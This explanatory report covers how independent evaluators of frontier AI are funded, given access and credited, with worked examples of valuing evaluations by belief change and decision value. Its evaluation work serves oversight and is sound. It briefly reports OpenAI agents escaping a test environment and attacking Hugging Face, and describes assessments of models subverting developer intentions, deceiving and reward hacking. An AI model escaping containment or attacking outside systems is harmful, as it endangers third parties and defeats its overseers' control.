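# Paying and crediting independent evaluators of AI systems

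## What independent evaluators do and how they are paid today

An evaluation of an AI system is a test or investigation of what the system can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Some evaluations are question sets, such as the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. In others, testers give a model a long software task to see whether it can finish, attack its safeguards (red-teaming), or read its training records for signs of deception. The developer, the company that built the system, runs many such tests itself. An independent evaluator is a person or organisation that does this work and has no stake in the developer.

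METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is one of the most prominent evaluators. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded the nonprofit in 2022. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, one of its best-known findings is a measurement of how long a task AI agents can complete on their own, which is now used in forecasts of when AI could have transformative effects.

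Developers commission much of the outside testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside laboratories that test unreleased models by their own methods, specialists who try out scenarios from their own field, and reviewers who check OpenAI's methods without repeating the experiments. OpenAI chose a methods review for gpt-oss, which it released for anyone to modify, because few outside groups had the infrastructure to rerun its worst-case experiments, and it changed the final procedure in response to the reviewers' comments. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also test models, under voluntary agreements. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits government testers with finding an attack so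 general that the company rebuilt the architecture of its defence instead of fixing a single vulnerability.

The audience of an evaluation is the people whose beliefs or decisions it should inform. They can be regulators, business customers, the general public or the developer's staff, who must decide whether to release a model. They want different things from a test, and most never deal with the evaluator directly.

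### Claims, beliefs and incentives

A claim is a statement about an AI system that an evaluation can provide evidence for or against, such as "this model has never tried to get around its developer's controls". The prior is the probability someone gives the claim before learning the evaluation's result, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards.

For example, suppose a buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that a house has damp, and hires a surveyor who detects damp in 90% of damp houses but wrongly reports it in 10% of dry ones. Out of 100 such houses, the surveyor would report damp in 18 of the 20 damp ones and 8 of the 80 dry ones. After a report of damp, the buyer's posterior probability of damp should therefore be 18 in 26, or about 69%. After a clean report, it should be 2 in 74, or about 3%.

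Now suppose that an estate agent recommended the surveyor, and that the agent earns a commission only if the sale goes through. This gives the surveyor an incentive to keep quiet about some of what he finds, because the agent will then recommend him again. Say he suppresses half of his damp reports. When he does report damp, the chance of damp is still 69% (9 in 13). But after a clean report, the chance of damp is now about 13% (11 in 87), more than four times as high as with the honest surveyor. A buyer who doesn't know about the agent will still believe it is 3%.

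So this kind of bad incentive makes an evaluation less credible when it finds no problems, but not when it finds some. This matters for AI because a developer about to release a model would most like to publish an evaluation that found no problems.

### Where the money and the credit come from

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors either direct payment or free use of its models, though some decline on principle. OpenAI says that no payment depends on the result. Anthropic has also bought outside evaluations. In 2024 it invited groups to propose new tests, offering a pilot of a few weeks followed by either further support or a letter of intent to buy the finished product, as The Stack reported in *Anthropic dangles funding to build valuation tools for AI model safety*.

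Much larger sums followed in September 2026, when Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, the consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. That averages at least $200 million a year each, though the investment covers more than fees. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic will fund the work directly, even though it holds that the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet. Accenture is also Anthropic's largest deployment of Claude Code, its programming tool. A firm that both buys heavily from a developer and is paid by it is hard to call independent in the sense given above.

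METR says on its website that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it access to models and free tokens (the units in which developers meter model use). It relies on donors, whose support has grown quickly. METR received commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, compared with $13.6 million in 2024. Commitments can run over several years, so the two figures don't give an exact growth rate. Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models, raised $40 million in a funding round from investors, who presumably expect to earn it back from the company's customers. Governments fund CAISI and AISI, and METR provides technical assistance to the European AI Office.

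Cash may not be the scarcest resource now. Barnes told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard. METR worries that the number of people able to do this work is growing too slowly.

Access is also scarce, and it serves as non-cash compensation for evaluators. An evaluator that loses one donor can look for another, but only OpenAI can grant access to its unreleased models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, which can make their results less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

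Finally, evaluators can earn credit through publication and the reputation that comes with it, but the developer can control this too. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 require an assessor to submit any publication for written approval, and they classify the assessor's work product and the contract terms as confidential. One excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have all published reports after such a review. An evaluator under this contract still needs the developer's agreement to earn public credit for work on an unreleased model.

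Politics and law are adding to the demand for independent evaluators. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The Accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, September 2026). Illinois law will require annual audits from 2028.

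### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company with access like an employee's. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun with METR. Anthropic modelled the arrangement on bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside a large bank because the bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does. Clubic notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic concedes the parallel is imperfect.

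According to a Reuters report on CNA, the company is developing three levels of access:

- At the first level, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio works on these terms, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- At the second level, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluators can challenge those in public.
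- At the third level, which METR has, evaluators get employee-like access and much the same publication rights as at the second.

Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds architecture details for fear of leaks, since the evaluators may also work for other companies, but tries to share them after internal approval when the stakes justify it. The six work separately even from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories it set in advance, and METR may say publicly that a redaction goes too far, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.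 METR has promised to disclose the scope, access and other limits of its work in its report, as NDTV reported in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

METR takes no payment, under its rule against compensation, while Anthropic funds Accenture's work. It is unclear from the reported terms whether SecureBio takes a fee. Accenture's work is at an early stage, and its access and publication rights are more limited than METR's.

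These terms are better for evaluators than what the developers first wanted. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. One of its sources said Anthropic had become more open during the talks.

METR's report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research shows why the right to redact matters. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of the period from March 2024 to October 2025 (with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Anthropic let that conclusion be published even though it was bad news, but METR disclosed that the company had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz,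 identifies the analysis of possible bottlenecks as part of what was redacted. Readers therefore have to take a good part of METR's reasoning on trust.

Some critics doubt that the arrangement can work. A month before the terms came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too little independence and too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The argument about independence rests partly on METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's decision to give up its veto answers some of this criticism, but not the point about authority, because METR can publish a warning but can't make Anthropic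 act on it.

The staffing objection looks strong to me-too sceptics and supporters of the scheme alike.

In *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (Global Security Mag), Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomes the move but says that large banks get rotating teams of resident examiners, whereas six people at Anthropic will spend most of their capacity keeping up with the paperwork. An earlier investigation at OpenAI supports his concern. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit went in afterwards, initially for two days and eventually for six. According to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026), they admitted that there was so much material that they had to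 hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated significantly worse than a human researcher's.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's promise in September. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and presented them as support for its commitments under the White House Accord (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The terms vary considerably between assessors.

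Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the fullest account of an evaluator's work and funding. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, examining how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored). Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices, infrastructure and temporary workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant each request for further access. Transluce will publish its requests and identify those OpenAI declined.

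Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the text in advance and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. This is a serious gap because the public has no other way to learn about such a model. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will document its working conditions according to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions, which should at least make them easier to compare with other evaluators' conditions.

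Apollo Research will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will assess four claims, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026): that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

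The rule is tighter for what employees tell Apollo. Apollo can publish that information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal. So when an employee reports a problem, the public may learn little more than that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

METR intends to assess misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, choosing its own priorities within the agreed access. It also has a preliminary agreement for a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI did not define the "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements" and acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

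Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish what it learns. Its "deep access" is the vaguest of the terms. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that Goodfire turned down an acquisition by OpenAI for more than $5 billion. It is not clear from the reported terms whether Goodfire or Apollo takes a fee for the assessment.

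Critics mostly compare this access with what Altman had promised, and they are right that it falls short. Transluce itself says that its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages (WXPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones objects more broadly that an investigation is hardly independent when its subject has the final say over much of what the investigators examine.

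OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can use an existing process to get statements from OpenAI about things they have learned informally. The reply is fair as far as it goes, but being allowed to ask for information is much weaker than being entitled to it. Mowshowitz takes roughly the middle position. He considers the assessors credible and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but thinks the programme still falls short of the September pledge.

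### Why reward is a design problem

Paying for evaluations is hard because buyers can't easily see how much effort went into one or how good it is. An evaluator who finds no deception in a model may have studied a safe model or searched badly, and the report can look the same either way. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and that companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Even simple tests can mislead, because their results can shift with the order of the answer options, according to advice from Anthropic that Ryan summarises in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

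The benefits also go largely to people who did not pay. Once METR publishes a finding, rival developers, governments and customers can all use it for free, so each has reason to wait for someone else to fund the next one. Economists call this a public good problem, and the usual remedy is a common fund or tax. Anthropic has said it prefers pooled or government money, which is consistent with that remedy.

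For now, those with access to a system often have a stake in the result of its evaluation. Developers choose who carries out the reviews, as experts told Reuters, and can restrict what reviewers see or publish. Developers would still have this influence if every evaluator refused payment, because they could decline to invite an evaluator back. There is evidence from other industries on how strongly the payer influences what an evaluator reports.

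Fixing one of these problems can easily make another worse. OpenAI offers a fee that does not depend on the result, which removes the direct reward for a pleasing answer but pays the same for a careless search as for a thorough one. A bounty, a payment for each reported flaw, rewards the search, but an evaluator who looks hard and finds nothing earns nothing, even when the audience most needed a trustworthy all-clear.

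## What makes an evaluation valuable

A funder has to decide what it wants from an evaluation before choosing between a flat fee, a bounty and some other reward. An evaluation can change what people believe, leave them less uncertain, or improve their decisions. It can do any one of these without the others, so rewarding one may do little to encourage the rest.

Belief movement is how far a result shifts the audience's probability for a claim, in either direction and whether or not the shift is right. Uncertainty reduction is how much less uncertain the audience is after the result. Decision value is how much better the audience can expect its decisions to be with the evaluation than without it. Statisticians have other measures too. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of Information*, describes a widespread feeling among them that the information in an experiment is too intangible to characterise.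 The paper also describes review articles that list many measures without identifying what they have in common.

### A test for help to novices

Suppose the audience assigns a prior probability of 0.20 to the claim that a model gives novices material help with a dangerous laboratory task. Suppose also that a test comes out positive with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false.

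Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would give material help, and 180 of those would test positive. Of the other 800, 160 would also test positive. The probability that a model gives material help is therefore 180 in 340, or 0.53, after a positive result and 20 in 660, or 0.03, after a negative one. Nearly half of the positive results would be false alarms, even though the test is quite good.

A positive result raises the audience's probability by 33 percentage points and a negative one lowers it by 17. Economists often square these changes, which gives 0.109 and 0.029. The chance of a positive result is 34%, so the expected squared change is 0.34 × 0.109 + 0.66 × 0.029, or 0.056.

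One common measure of uncertainty is the variance, p(1 − p), where p is the probability the audience gives the claim. It is zero when the audience is certain either way and highest, at 0.25, when p is one half. In this example, the variance starts at 0.16, then rises to 0.249 after a positive result or falls to 0.029 after a negative one. The expected variance after the result is 0.104, so the expected reduction is also 0.056.

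The other common measure is entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The audience starts with 0.722 bits and ends with 0.998 after a positive result or 0.196 after a negative one. On average the test removes 0.253 bits, about 35% of the initial uncertainty, and the variance falls by the same percentage.

By either measure, a positive result leaves the audience more uncertain than before. The audience was fairly confident that the model gave no material help, and now it considers both possibilities about equally likely. But this is probably the result it most needed to hear. If a funder paid for the uncertainty that each result actually removed, an evaluator would lose money on every positive result in this example and would be better off withholding it.

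### Why movement and uncertainty reduction match on average

The two figures match at 0.056 because expected squared movement equals the expected reduction in variance for any test, provided that the audience updates its beliefs correctly from a correct prior. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) show this in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*.

Their proof starts from the fact that a rational person can't predict which way her own beliefs will move. If she expected the test to raise her probability on average, she should raise it now. So the possible posteriors, weighted by how likely they are, must average out to the prior: here, 0.34 × 0.53 + 0.66 × 0.03 = 0.20. Now let p be the prior and q the posterior. The squared movement minus the reduction in variance is

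(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The first factor on the right, 2p − 1, is fixed before the test. The second, p − q, is zero on average, so the whole expression is too, although it can be nonzero for a particular result. In the novice test it is +0.198 after a positive result and −0.102 after a negative one, and these cancel when weighted by their probabilities.

The equality also holds over a series of results. If the audience eventually learns for certain whether the claim was true, the expected sum of the squared movements in its belief equals the initial variance. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two coin tosses and wants to know whether both will be heads. Her prior is one quarter, so her initial variance is 3/16. If the first toss is heads, she moves to one half and then to either zero or one, for a total squared movement of 5/16. If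 the first toss is tails, she moves to zero and stays there, for a total of 1/16. These two cases are equally likely, so the expected total is 3/16, the same as the initial variance.

Each claim therefore has a fixed budget for how much rational beliefs about it should move. In the novice example the budget is 0.16, and this test is expected to use 0.056 of it. Splitting the work into more reports can't increase the budget. If the audience's beliefs about many such claims keep moving by much more than the claims' budgets, either the audience is overreacting or someone is misleading it.

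Real people do overreact. Augenblick and Rabin examined forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than three thousand people and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Forecasters who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. In the betting market Betfair, movement and uncertainty reduction were close to equal after the economists removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. Brown and Chan (2025) found in *How Much Can I Make?* that Americans' beliefs about their future wages moved more than five times as much as their uncertainty fell.

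An evaluation's value also depends on the strength of its evidence. According to *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence. They will therefore see a poor test as more informative than it is and a good test as less informative, which makes it harder to compare evaluators by the reactions they get.

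Surveys add error because people's stated probabilities vary from one survey to the next even when they have learned nothing. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) shows that this noise inflates measured movement at every step but cancels out of measured uncertainty reduction. Suppose each stated probability has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. That adds 2 × 0.05², or 0.005, to the squared movement between one survey and the next. Over twelve monthly intervals it adds 0.06, more movement than the novice test is expected to produce.

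### When information changes a decision

Economists value information by what people can do with it. Suppose the developer will lose $10 million if the claim is true, unless it adds a safeguard that costs $3 million. Without the test, the expected loss is $2 million, so the developer wouldn't buy the safeguard. A positive result raises the expected loss to $5.3 million, so the developer buys the safeguard, for an expected gain of $2.3 million. A negative result doesn't change the developer's decision. A positive result has a 34% chance, so the test is worth about $0.78 million, which is the most the developer should pay for it. A perfect test would be worth $1.4 million.

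If the safeguard costs $6 million, the same test still moves the developer's belief by 33 points, but it is worth nothing to the developer because the expected loss is less than the price of the safeguard even after a positive result. The test is also worthless if the safeguard costs $0.2 million, because the developer will buy it whatever the result.

An evaluation can be worth a lot even if it changes a developer's belief only slightly. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and would prevent a $2 billion loss, which the developer thinks has a 1.5% chance of occurring. The expected loss is $30 million, so the developer would buy the safeguard. If a test then lowers the probability by one percentage point, to 0.5%, the expected loss falls to $10 million, and dropping the safeguard gives the developer an expected net gain of $10 million.

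An evaluation's value depends on whether it moves the decision-maker's belief across the cutoff at which the best action changes. In the first example the cutoff is 0.30, the cost of the safeguard divided by the loss it would prevent. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) gives the example of a decision-maker with a cutoff of 0.5. News that moves her belief from 0.49 to 0.9 is very valuable, but news that moves it from 0.51 to 0.9 is worth nothing, because she would have taken the same action without it.

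Audiences with different cutoffs can therefore disagree about which of two tests is better. Compare the novice test with a stricter one that comes out positive with probability 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.01 if it is false. As before, the potential loss is $10 million and the prior is 0.20.

| | Novice test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after a positive result | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Probability after a negative result | 0.03 | 0.11 |
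| Expected reduction in variance | 0.056 | 0.064 |
| Expected information | 0.253 bits | 0.229 bits |
| Value if the safeguard costs $0.5 million | $0.13 million | nothing |
| Value if the safeguard costs $3 million | $0.78 million | $0.68 million |
| Value if the safeguard costs $6 million | nothing | $0.35 million |

The stricter test is better for someone who needs strong evidence before acting, and the novice test is better for someone who needs a trustworthy all-clear. Even the two measures of uncertainty rank them differently. The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1951 that one test is at least as good as another for every decision-maker only if you could reproduce the second test's results by adding random errors to the first's. You can't reproduce either of these tests' results from the other's in this way, and I expect the same is true of most pairs of real evaluations.

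The two measures of uncertainty disagree because each is a kind of average over possible cutoffs, with different weights. Frankel and Kamenica show that, for a claim that is either true or false, variance gives equal weight to every cutoff between 0 and 1. With equal weights, the novice test is worth an average of 2.8% of the potential loss, exactly half its reduction in variance. Entropy gives far more weight to cutoffs near 0 and 1, so a cutoff of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. Bits are therefore the better summary for an audience that would act on a small chance of catastrophe, though knowing the audience's actual cutoff is better still.

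Frankel and Kamenica also work out which measures of information match the value of news in at least one decision problem. A measure qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- News that leaves beliefs unchanged contains no information.
- No news contains a negative amount of information.
- The order in which two pieces of news arrive makes no difference to the total information expected from them.

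Squared movement qualifies, and it is paired with variance. Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, also qualifies, and it is paired with entropy. In the novice test, this divergence is 0.383 bits for a positive result and 0.187 bits for a negative one, so both results count as informative. The average is again 0.253 bits.

The plain distance between prior and posterior fails the third condition. If the audience learns the truth about the novice claim all at once, the expected distance is 0.32. If it sees the test result first and learns the truth later, the expected total is 0.43, although it ends up knowing the same thing. A funder who paid by distance would therefore reward evaluators for releasing their findings in instalments. With squared movement, the expected total is 0.16 either way. Frankel and Kamenica show that, in the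 settings they study, the measures that meet their conditions are the only payment schemes that never reward delay. Paying directly for squared movement is still risky, because an evaluator who exaggerates can move a trusting audience further than an honest evaluator can.

A result that shifts people's beliefs can also be popular for reasons unrelated to decisions. *Suspense and surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) models audiences that enjoy having their beliefs moved, as mystery readers and sports fans do. Press coverage of an evaluation may partly reflect the same enjoyment.

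### Whose beliefs count

The same result changes different people's beliefs by different amounts. After a positive novice test, someone who started at a probability of 0.02 should move to 0.08, and someone who started at 0.60 should move to 0.87. A developer that has already run the same test in private won't move. So it makes little sense to describe an evaluation's effect on beliefs without naming the audience.

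One way to judge an evaluation's value is to count the people who will act on the result, weighting each person by what is at stake in their decisions. This is better than counting readers, since one regulator who can delay a release can matter more than a million people who only hear about the result. For example, Transluce's findings about OpenAI's internal models will go to a board committee and not to the public, so their value depends mostly on what that committee and OpenAI do with them.

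But the people who make the decision may not bear all its consequences. Suppose that only $1 million of the $10 million loss would fall on the developer and the rest on the public. The developer would then never buy the $3 million safeguard, so the test would be worthless to it. A regulator who could require the safeguard and cared about the whole loss would still value the test at $0.78 million. This is a reason not to let developers' willingness to pay determine which evaluations get done. Evaluations can also do harm, because a report that a model helps novices with a dangerous task may inform the people who would misuse it.

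The audience's prior can also be wrong, in which case a test can leave the audience worse off. In the standard theory, information never has negative value because a decision-maker can always ignore it, but this assumes she knows what the evidence means. Suppose the audience believes the novice claim has a probability of 0.20, but only 5% of such models give material help. After a positive result, the audience thinks the probability is 0.53 and buys the safeguard, but the true probability is about 0.19, below the cutoff of 0.30. On average, the test then makes the audience about $0.26 million worse off. An evaluator can reduce this danger by publishing the test's error rates and an estimate of how common the problem is along with the result.

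### What moved the AI Futures Project's dates

Even with a known audience, it is hard to tell how much of a change in belief an evaluation caused. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought forward its estimates of when AI would automate coding. It defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

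METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete were a major reason. The forecasters added data on three newly evaluated models and switched to METR's revised set of tasks, on which progress looked faster. They had estimated that task length was doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now estimated 4 months and Lifland 4.5. But Kokotajlo also reduced the length of the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to complete with 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The group also cited the rapid growth in revenue from Anthropic's coding tool and the continued confidence of some researchers at AI companies.

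This rough calculation assumes that task length doubles at a constant rate, which is much simpler than the group's own model. Getting from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so dropping that requirement saves almost nine months at the old rate and about six at the new one. Kokotajlo's estimate moved by roughly a year and a half, so the new criterion explains between a third and a half of the shift. The share depends on whether you apply the criterion before or after the faster doubling time, and neither order is more correct.

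METR can't take credit for all of the remainder either. Part of it came from METR changing its set of tasks, which improved the measurement and was not a change in the models. And if METR had published nothing, the forecasters would still have used Opus 4.6 and seen the revenue figures, and would probably have moved their estimates part of the way. But Lifland's estimate moved about as much as Kokotajlo's, and the update doesn't mention any change to Lifland's criterion. This suggests that faster measured progress could produce a shift of that size without a change in criterion, although Lifland's later starting date left more room for it.

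The group's next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shows the opposite pattern. It reports that the dates got only slightly earlier, but that better modelling and evidence left the forecasters "somewhat more confident". Someone who looked only at the median dates would conclude that the new evidence had barely changed the forecasts. But a median can stay still while the forecaster grows more confident that very early and very late dates are wrong. Detecting this requires asking for the probability of automation by each of several dates.

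New evidence doesn't always make forecasters more confident. A reader asked the AI Futures Project how much a year of new data should reduce its uncertainty. It replied that uncertainty should fall in expectation, "or else we're messing something up", but could easily rise, especially if the data pointed to later dates. The novice test should also reduce uncertainty in expectation, but could easily increase it, especially if the result is positive.

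### Asking for forecasts in advance

You can avoid some of these problems by asking people, before a result is known, how they would react to it. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies expert prediction, did this for biological risk. It surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a report carried by Wish Pittsburgh. It asked them for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people, and then for the same probability under thirteen scenarios in which AI had achieved various results by early 2026.

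The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert's risk estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected AI to do this after 2030, but FRI and SecureBio found by April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model already had.

These numbers pass a basic consistency check. An expert's overall estimate should be the average of her estimates with and without the result, weighted by how likely she thinks the result is. So 0.3% and 1.5% are consistent only if she gives the result a probability of at most 20%, which fits with most participants expecting it years later. The check is only approximate, because the median expert may differ from one question to another.

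The shift from 0.3% to 1.5% would be only 0.00014 as squared movement, less than a seven-hundredth of the figure for a positive novice test, but it would mean at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, because the disaster in question kills at least 100,000 people. In the study's scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%, or 0.4% if AI companies adopted safeguards against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. If the experts are right, those measures would reduce the risk far more once AI has such a capability than they would at the baseline risk of 0.3%, so a government deciding whether to require them has good reason to pay for tests for that capability.

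However, the fivefold increase doesn't measure the value of the virology test alone. If AI matched top virologists years ahead of schedule, that would also suggest that AI was improving quickly in general. Several of the other scenarios raised the estimate by a similar amount, so the experts were probably reacting partly to this broader signal. You therefore can't add up the increases from different tests.

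People may also not react as they said they would. Some months after o3 met the condition, FRI asked 77 forecasters to estimate the risk of a similar disaster in 2028. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median was again 0.3%, not 1.5%. The two groups were different, and the second question was slightly broader because it also covered outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Some participants may not have known about o3's result, or may have expected safeguards to offset it. Still, this is a reason to be cautious about paying evaluators according to what people predict they would believe.

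The second survey measured how forecasters reacted to a real experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit, had randomly assigned 153 novices to work on laboratory tasks either with the internet alone or with AI models as well. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, and the difference was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 27% with AI and 12% without. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Once they knew the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

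Many of the forecasters had good reason not to change their estimates, because the trial left a lot of room for doubt. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* estimates that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, while the forecasts were about 2028. The forecasters did expect to respond to a stronger result. If a repeat of the trial in 2026 found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the risk would be 0.7%.

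Parry and colleagues can't say how much of the fall was due to the trial, because the forecasters saw one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results. The range of estimates narrowed considerably, which either could have caused. Other news from the intervening three months could also have affected the forecasts. A better design would show the trial's results to a randomly chosen half of the forecasters, question both halves at the same time, and only then let them see each other's answers. The difference between the halves' answers would be a fair estimate of how the results affected their beliefs.

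## Credit through citation and publication

Evaluators can earn citations as well as money. Universities and grant committees consider citation counts when deciding whom to hire or fund, and journalists and officials are more likely to call someone whose work others cite. Once an evaluation is public, anyone can cite it for free and without the developer's permission.

Citation is a flawed form of credit because people cite work that is useful to them, whether or not it is right. According to *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, scientists choose citations mainly to persuade readers of the value of their own work. Even Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, thought citations reflected a source's utility rather than its quality.

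In psychology, citations don't predict whether a finding will replicate (whether a repeat of the study would give the same result), according to *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*. *Pandora's Box* recounts that Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy compared studies across psychology, economics and general science journals, and found that those that failed to replicate had more citations than those that replicated. However, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) studied 228 psychology papers in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, and estimated that a published failure to replicate was associated with an average fall of 14% in citations. Even after a fall of that size, an author keeps most of the credit for a wrong result. Many authors don't face even that risk. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* covers 89 highly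 cited studies, only 24 of which had a replication that met its criteria.

In systems biology, models that others could reproduce got an average of 3.4 more citations between 2013 and 2020 than models they couldn't, or about 30% more, according to *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations*. A likely reason is that researchers can only build on a model if they can get it to run. The same should hold for benchmarks, the standard question sets and tasks developers use to compare AI models, though a benchmark that runs perfectly can still mark right answers wrong.

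### What a citation count leaves out

A citation count doesn't measure how much an evaluation changed people's beliefs, because it goes up by one whether the evaluation changed the citing author's mind, confirmed what she already thought or gave her an example of bad work. It also doesn't measure how much the evaluation reduced uncertainty, because it can keep rising after there is little left to learn. When every leading model scores near the top of a benchmark, the audience learns almost nothing from one more score, but the paper that reports it still cites the benchmark.

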